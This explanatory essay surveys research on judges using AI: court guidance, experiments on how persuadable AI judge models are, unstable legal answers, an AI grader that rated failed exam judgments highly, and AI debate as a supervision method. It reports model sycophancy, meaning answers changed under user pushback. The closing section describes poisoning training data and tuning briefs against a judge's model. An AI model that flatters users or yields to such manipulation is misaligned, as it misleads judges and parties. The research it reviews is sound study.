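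The task force advised against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommended extreme caution on novel legal questions, which makes sense because a model has little relevant text to draw on and a clerk has no settled answer to check its output against. It said that users should independently verify everything AI produces, and that they and whoever approves its use remain accountable for the work. It also suggested that courts define which tasks their approved tools may perform, and that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI.

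Following the advice on verification would have prevented both withdrawn rulings, but so would following the judges' existing procedures. The guidance leaves each court to decide what verification involves and who must confirm that it happened. Disclosure would have been useful inside chambers, because the next reader would have known what to check if a note had said that an intern's research came from ChatGPT. The task force intended the guidance to be temporary and was still considering permanent policies in October 2025. The Administrative Office also told Congress that it had no systematic national tracking of how judges respond to suspected AI errors in filings.

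Other countries have set different limits on judges' use of AI. The English guidance of December 2023 described AI as potentially useful for summarizing text and for administrative work, but recommended against using it for legal research or analysis. Summaries still need checking, because one that omits a party's best argument can mislead a judge even if it cites no authority. Canada's Federal Court promised in December 2023 to consult the public before any use of AI, and automated decision-making tools in particular, in making its judgments and orders.

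## AI as an aid to the judge, and arguments that persuade without being right

A judge can check every citation in two briefs, find nothing wrong, and still rule for the side with the weaker case because its brief was more persuasive. AI could make this more common by helping a party make a weak case look strong, but it could also help prevent it if judges use it to find the weak points in each side's argument.

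### Why a judge should be persuadable, within limits

Each party's right to be heard means little if its arguments could not change the result. Hearing both sides also makes a correct decision more likely, because each has a reason to raise what the other left out. But if a judge always adopts the more skillful argument, the party with the better lawyer wins, and that is often the one with more money.

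In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) set out to measure where AI models fall between these extremes. Persuadability is how much a decision changes with the quality of the advocate when the law and facts stay the same. Some persuadability is desirable, because a judge should rule differently when one lawyer finds a decisive exception that another would have missed. It becomes a problem when the same legal point wins or loses depending on how well a lawyer phrases it.

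### Four AI advocates and 20 AI judges

Suttle and Lillis needed disputes without an obvious answer, so they chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. Five came from US federal appeals courts, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. They wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each, covering both sides of every case.

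Twenty judge configurations, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then decided the cases. In each trial, the judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, each written by a different advocate. Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so it should have won about half its trials if only the law and facts mattered.

Suppose two advocates face each other *n* times before the same judge model, and one wins *x* trials and the other *y*. The judge's persuadability for that pair is

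*p* = |*x* − *y*| / (2*n*)

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, *p* is 50/200, or 0.25. It is zero if they win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. A party's chance of winning would rise by 2*p*, on average, if it swapped advocates with its opponent. When *p* is 0.25, that is a rise of 50 percentage points.

The strongest advocate beat the weakest in about 63 percent of trials with the least persuadable judge model and in over 90 percent with the most persuadable. Swapping those two advocates would therefore change a party's chance of winning by about 26 percentage points with the first judge and about 81 with the second. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58 and about 70 percent of the time.

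A low figure can mean that a judge model reached its own view of the case, or that it could not tell a good argument from a bad one. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis reran some trials with the order of the parties reversed. They also had each model decide the cases without any arguments, then showed it only GPT-5.1's argument for the other side.

| Judge model | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Result changed when order reversed | Result changed by one-sided argument |
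|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning* | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |

*Gemini 3.1 Pro in the last two columns.

GPT-5-nano seems the hardest to persuade, but more than half of its decisions depended on which party came first, so it was probably choosing almost at random. Gemini's decisions were much steadier, which suggests that its resistance to the stronger advocate did not come from random choice. A court that selected a tool only for being hard to persuade could therefore choose the worst judge in the table.

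Reversing the order of the parties, which has no legal significance, changed at least 11 percent of every model's decisions. Anyone using a model to compare two briefs should run the comparison in both orders and treat a changed answer as a sign that the model is of little help on that case.

Models can also defer to the user. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the one-sided argument as a reply to its own earlier decision, it changed its answer in 55 percent of trials, compared with 11 percent otherwise. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which results from training models to be helpful. A chatbot may therefore agree with a clerk who argues with it rather than give an independent opinion.

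### Legal content or better writing

The stronger advocates' success would be less worrying if it came from finding better legal points. To test whether it did, the researchers had a model argue against a copy of itself that was also given a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won 51 to 68 percent of trials across all eight matchups, so legal content made some difference. But only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own, and giving every advocate the summary barely narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker advocates.

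The choice of advocate also tended to matter more in US cases than in Irish ones. Models probably know more US law, so this is further, though weak, evidence that they were responding to legal substance.

Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side of the same case and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges also consistently rated GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. The AI judges may have been responding to something that human readers do not value, but the graduates agreed with each other too rarely to be a good standard for comparison.

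The experiment does not show that AI judges are easier to sway than human ones, because no human judges read the same arguments. Real briefs are also longer, and the other side can answer them, which should expose some empty rhetoric. The newest models in the main experiment date from late 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### Different answers to the same question

An AI judge's decision can change even when the arguments stay the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models 500 questions from US appeals that had split the judges two to one. They asked each question 20 times in identical words, with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 percent.

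A legal expert compared conflicting answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in them. The model had weighed the same considerations differently each time. One commercial speech dispute depended on whether a restriction was "more extensive than is necessary", and the models sometimes found that it was and sometimes that it was not. A judge who asked once would get a reasonable opinion for one side, with no sign that the next attempt might favor the other.

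All three models date from 2024, and newer ones seem more consistent. When Suttle and Lillis repeated questions without arguments, the large commercial models gave their most common answer 89 to 97 percent of the time. But repetition tests only one kind of consistency. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) examined how models interpret the ordinary meaning of legal texts, and found that changing the format of the question could lead to "wildly different conclusions".

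### GPT-4o and 31 federal judges

A perfectly stable model could still weigh considerations differently from a human judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested GPT-4o with an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in a war crimes case, with four versions that varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

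Sympathy influenced the human judges more than precedent did. GPT-4o gave more weight to precedent, as law students had in the earlier experiment. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports that the model dismissed the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant even when told to consider sympathy.

In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described another experiment on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or law wrong. Posner still doubts that this makes models better judges, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

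He argues that experienced judges know when a strict reading of the rules would be unjust. That may be true, but the war crimes experiment does not show that sympathy led to better rulings, and an unpopular defendant might well prefer GPT-4o. The experiment also used a single case and a model from 2024. Its findings are consistent with the persuadability results, because a model can ignore an emotional appeal and still favor the more polished of two legal arguments.

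### A failed exam that another model graded highly

An AI that judges use to test legal arguments must be able to detect bad reasoning even when it is well written. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the 2025 written exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model had to write a judgment from a set of facts, with access to legal provisions and earlier rulings.

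The official jury gave GPT-4.1 a score of 37 out of 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 30, and Bielik, a small Polish model, 8. The pass mark was 50. None of them earned any points for using the right legal provisions. GPT-4o then graded the same three judgments after being given the jury's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It awarded 88, 90 and 85 points, including 28 out of 30 for legal provisions each time.

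The writing also misled the jury at first, making the judgments look legally valid. One comment on GPT-4.1's judgments was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When the human graders read carefully, they found errors that GPT-4o had either failed to detect or not penalized.

This was one exam with one AI grader from 2024, and newer graders seem stricter. In *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), four more recent models graded 23 models' answers to 74 questions from Brazilian exams for judges. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, averaging 6.97 out of 10, and the four graders ranked the models almost identically. But no human jury graded the same answers, and Pires and colleagues acknowledge that the graders' agreement doesn't show that their grades are correct. All four could have missed the same legal mistakes.

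### Whether two opposed AI arguments help a weaker judge

A human judge can use AI without letting it decide or grade anything. In one approach, which AI safety researchers call debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge chooses between them. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They reasoned that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, so the side with the right answer should have an advantage. If they are right, a judge could use AI arguments on questions that the judge could not easily check alone.

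Early experiments with debate gave mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they could not read in full. In 2023 and 2024, debate did help when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

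Recent experiments have compared debate between AIs with advice from a single AI that argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. GPT-4o served as the adviser or the debaters. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. The table shows the share of correct judgments before and after the debate or advice.

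| Experiment | Judges | Two opposed advisers | One adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 84% → 77% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | Not tested |

Debate helped the human judges in both experiments, but a single adviser did not. Even with debate, 30 percent of their judgments were wrong in one experiment and 42 percent in the other, so it is far from a reliable way to find the truth. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse, though that drop could be due to chance.

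Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. In their experiment, one model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, a second criticized or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five model combinations, where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them.

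Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and computer code is easier to check than a legal argument. But the condition makes sense for courts too, because an objection helps a judge who looks up the cited opinion and may only confuse one who doesn't.

### How a court differs from a debate experiment

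The researchers could tell that debate helped because they knew the right answers, but a legal question that divides appeal judges has no agreed answer to compare with. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with a jury of AI models that judged 60 debates. The jurors were unanimous in only 38.3 percent of decisions, and without human experts the researchers could not tell whether the verdicts were right.

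The experiments also used evenly matched debaters, often two copies of the same model with the same word limit, whereas litigants may have very different resources. The trials by Suttle and Lillis are closer to a real court in this respect, and in them the stronger advocate usually had a large advantage whichever side it was on. Debate may therefore favor the richer party in a lawsuit, even if it favors the truth when the debaters are equally matched.

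Lawyers must argue for their client within the rules, even if they privately think the other side is right. Debate experiments often assign models a side too, but a model may not argue both sides equally well. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuade better when they defend positions that match their prior beliefs. If both parties use models with the same leaning, the party arguing against that leaning may get a weaker brief for reasons unrelated to the law.

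Judges in court have an advantage over those in many of these experiments because they can look up the legal sources. Debate helped most reliably when the judge could not see the evidence, so it may be more useful for finding the important page in a huge record than for resolving a disagreement about a ten-page opinion that everyone can read.

### The case for testing arguments in chambers

Suppose a landlord's lawyer files a polished brief and a tenant without a lawyer files two confused pages. A judge could ask a model for the best legal argument for each party on the facts in the record. This would reduce the landlord's advantage in advocacy without changing the law or the evidence. It might also reveal an exception that neither side mentioned.

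Surveys suggest that a majority of federal judges already use AI in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School. One appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge disclosed this in writing, although the question turned out not to affect the result.

AI seems safest on questions that a clerk can verify quickly. On 101 earlier Polish cases, GPT-4.1 was correct about 98 percent of the time on formal matters such as filing dates, fees and who had been notified. The same model failed the written exam, so its accuracy on formal matters is no reason to trust its legal analysis.

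### The case against

A busy judge is likely to ask one model one question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person reviewing a single model's answer is like someone with a single adviser, the arrangement that did not help in the experiments. Rahman and colleagues found that only about half of the people who started with the right answer kept it when the adviser argued for the wrong one. A research tool is not instructed to defend a falsehood, so it should mislead people less often, but when it is wrong, no opposing adviser is there to object.

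An AI memo can also seem more neutral than a party's brief. Coan and Surden (2025) warn that decision-makers can easily overlook features of these systems that affect the legal analysis, in part because the output seems objective. A judge knows that the landlord's lawyer wants the landlord to win and reads the brief accordingly, but will find it much harder to tell which way an AI memo is biased.

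*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that models produce persuasive legal writing without doing the legal reasoning that makes a judge's opinion legitimate. This is a strong argument against letting a model decide a case or write the justification for the decision. It is a weaker argument against using a model to raise objections, because an objection can be sound whatever its source, and the judge can check it against the authorities.

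The parties also have a right to answer the material that a decision is based on. If a judge privately adopts a new argument from a model, the losing side never gets to point out its flaws. The judge should therefore ask for further briefing on any new point that might affect the ruling, just as they should when a clerk finds a new case.

On balance, the evidence supports using AI as a critic more than as an adviser on who should win. A judge could read the briefs, form a provisional view, and then ask the model for the best objection to it. Forming a view first makes the judge less likely to start from the model's answer. But a judge who doesn't have time to verify the objection is better off not asking for one.

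### When the parties and the judge use the same model

A critic is most useful when it catches what the parties overlooked. Suppose the plaintiff, the defendant and the judge each use a model that misses an important exception in 20 percent of cases. If the misses are independent, all three models will miss it in 0.8 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three use the same model and it always misses the same exceptions, they will all miss it in 20 percent of cases. The judge would then see two briefs and an AI memo that agree on the law, and could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

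Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In the 500 split appeals, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that pairs of models picked the same winner 70 to 79 percent of the time, although each model agreed with the court only 46 to 54 percent of the time. If their choices were unrelated, the models would have matched about half the time. The agreement may come partly from case summaries that favored one side, but similar training is another plausible cause.

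Some variety among AI models is still better than none. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss their answers after a debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer about twice as often as a wrong one (16.5 percent against 8.6 percent). On panels of different models, they gave up a wrong answer more often than a correct one (27.8 percent against 11.1 percent). A clerk who suspects that the parties used ChatGPT therefore has a reason to try another company's model, though the case for doing some of the research without AI is stronger.

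People could also create or exploit a shared weakness deliberately. A speaker at a Harvard Law School panel cited research by Google computer scientists suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in models' training data for as little as $60. A party who knows which model the judge uses could even more simply generate 50 versions of a brief, using only real citations, test them on that model, and file the one that wins most often.

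Keeping the choice of model secret would make this harder, but it would also prevent the parties from challenging a tool that may have influenced the ruling. One compromise is for judges to wait until the ruling to disclose which model they consulted and what they asked it. The losing party could then rerun the question with the order of the parties reversed and, if the answer changed, raise that on appeal.
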